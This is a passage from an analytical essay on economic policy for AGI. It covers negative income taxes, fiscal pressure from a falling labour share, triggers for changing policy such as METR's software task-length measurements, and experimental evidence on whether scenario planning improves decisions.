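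A separate Google DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, covers 24 labour, welfare and tax measures. Its scenarios range from mild shocks to a theoretical extreme in which the economy no longer needs labour. It recommends phasing in policies to keep regret low, starting with a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy.

A negative income tax pays people who earn little and withdraws the payment gradually as they earn more. Suppose it pays £10,000 to someone with no earnings and takes back 50p for every pound they earn, so the payment ends when they earn £20,000. In a country of 100 adults where five earn nothing and everyone else earns over £20,000, it costs £50,000. If another 40 people lose all their earnings, it costs £450,000. A fixed payment of £10,000 to everyone would cost £1 million in both cases. Like the income support in the regret example,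 the negative income tax costs little when little changes, and its spending rises without a new law if many people lose their earnings.

The paper used an automated evaluation with multiple AI agents, which makes it practical to judge 24 measures under many conditions. But agents that run on similar models may make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between economists who usually disagree.

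A policy that expands automatically needs revenue that grows automatically too. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examine this problem for the United States. They work out what would happen to federal debt in scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a higher share of income for capital in different ways. Because the effects are so uncertain, they think policies that work well in different scenarios would be especially valuable.

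The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues shows how growth could leave a government short of money. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. If output is 100 and workers receive 60, the government collects 24. In the scenario, output rises to 132.4 and the labour share falls to 45.2%, so the government collects 28.8. Its revenue grows by 20% while the economy grows by 32%. A promise to spend a fixed share of GDP on healthcare would then increase the deficit.

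Anthropic instead matches different policies to different scenarios. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes training grants, wage insurance and reform of occupational licensing to help workers change jobs. In its "10% scenario", the priority becomes expanding unemployment insurance, with extra support for particular sectors and basic needs. If AI becomes a general substitute for labour, governments would also have to consider how fast companies introduce it. According to Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), the main challenge would then be sharing the gains widely, not stimulating growth.

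Google DeepMind and Anthropic both sell the technology that some of these policies would tax or slow down, so a government should run its own comparison. A policy made for one scenario can do better in that scenario than a policy meant for all of them, but only if the government adopts it in time. The choice between the two therefore depends largely on how well the government can tell which scenario is approaching.

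### Triggers for changing course

A *trigger* is an observable event that planners agree in advance will make them change plans. Sarma and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the decision. Security measures should respond to AI capabilities, especially those that change the balance between attackers and defenders. Workforce policies can respond to labour market effects, such as job losses. Investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about when AGI will arrive.

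The three policies in the regret example show why the timing of a trigger matters. Suppose the ministry starts with retraining and switches to the fixed payment if a trigger indicates extreme change. Because the switch takes time, the fixed payment scores 7 instead of 10 in the extreme scenario. The largest regret of this plan is 3, compared with 5 for income support. If the trigger comes so late that the payment scores only 2, the largest regret rises to 8, and the ministry would have done better to choose income support from the start.

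False alarms also matter, because switching by mistake in the modest scenario would lower the score from 10 to 2, a loss of 8. Failing to switch in the extreme scenario would leave the score at −20 instead of 7, a loss of 27. If these are the only two possibilities, the ministry should switch once the extreme scenario has more than about a 23% chance (8/35).

Sarma and colleagues (2026) give two examples of triggers that should make planners revise scenarios in which AGI arrives late. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without human help. The other is the automation of more than half of AI research. Planners already need to check whether either trigger has been met.

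The software trigger is close and may already have been reached. In METR's measurements, the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled roughly every three months until February 2026, when it reached 12 hours. If "several weeks" means at least 80 hours of work, the same trend would have reached it around October 2026. In June, the Government Office for Science reported early signs that the length was rising to weeks. It also warned that the measurements concern particular software tasks, which AI completes only about half the time, and do not show that AI is equally autonomous in other work. Sarma and colleagues do not say in their summary how reliable the AI has to be, so two officials could disagree about whether the same results justify acting.

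The research trigger is harder to check because half of AI research could mean half of researchers' hours, half of the experiments or half of the important decisions. If AI wrote all the code and people chose every experiment, AI might meet the trigger under the first definition but not the last. METR's finding that well-scoped work at Anthropic had become twice as fast doesn't establish whether AI did half of that work. The work would go twice as fast if AI did half of it instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, but it could also go twice as fast if AI helped with every task and completed none alone.

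AI companies are best placed to measure this, and Sarma and colleagues want them to develop standard ways of doing so. A company may not want to be the only one to publish its results, since they could help competitors or attract regulators. The researchers therefore suggest voluntary industry-wide commitments, or information-sharing agreements that governments help arrange.

Other triggers can stop working without anyone noticing. Sarma and colleagues note that AI often reaches top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of their release, after which those benchmarks no longer show progress. They also think yearly reviews would be too slow if AI changed rapidly in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously. For a trigger to be usable, the government should specify who measures it, what result counts and what the government will do next. For example, a ministry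 could agree that if METR reports that AI can complete 80-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, it will review the subjects of its retraining courses within 30 days.

Waiting for job losses is risky when the response takes years to prepare. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the economy looks much the same until 2028, but unemployment in the extreme scenario reaches almost 12% in 2030. If a payment system took two years to build, a ministry that waited for a clear rise in unemployment might finish it after the worst of the shock. It would be safer to build the system now and start payments only when a trigger is met. If the extreme scenario never came, the ministry would have wasted the money spent on the system, but that is far less than the payments would cost.

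### Does scenario work improve decisions?

Many planners believe that scenarios make people less overconfident. Paul Schoemaker tested this with business students in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). The students gave ranges for uncertain quantities before and after working with scenarios, and their ranges tended to widen.

Wider ranges are an improvement if people start out overconfident, as they often do, but a wider range can still miss the outcome. An official who moved from expecting growth of 1 to 3% to expecting 0 to 8% would still be unprepared for 15%. The widening may also have the same cause as Tetlock's finding that scenarios inflate probabilities, since imagining more outcomes makes more of them seem possible.

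In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) studied the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on how the same options are worded. For example, people may support a programme that saves 90% of jobs but oppose one that loses 10%. In their experiment with management students, scenario planning reduced this effect and improved decision quality by their measure. This is encouraging for ministries, where much of the argument about AI and jobs concerns wording. However, the students were working on an exercise, without the budgetary and political pressures that officials face.

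Shardul Phadnis and three colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with people closer to real planners. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, experts judged long-term investments before and after considering them in scenarios. Their opinion of an investment changed according to how well it did in the scenario they used. Experts who worked with several scenarios also came to prefer more flexible investments.

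The preference for flexibility suggests that scenarios can lead experts to favour plans they can change when a trigger occurs. But the other result shows that the danger in the regret example also affects real experts. Testing a retraining programme only in *Augmented Growth* will probably raise someone's opinion of it, while testing it only in *Take-Off* will probably lower it.

These experiments measured judgements, not how decisions turned out years later. The British government could run a longer test, because its departments already use the scenarios. It could randomly choose half of the teams about to write a long-term plan and give them a full stress test. Three years later, it could compare how many plans in each group needed emergency changes and how much those changes cost.
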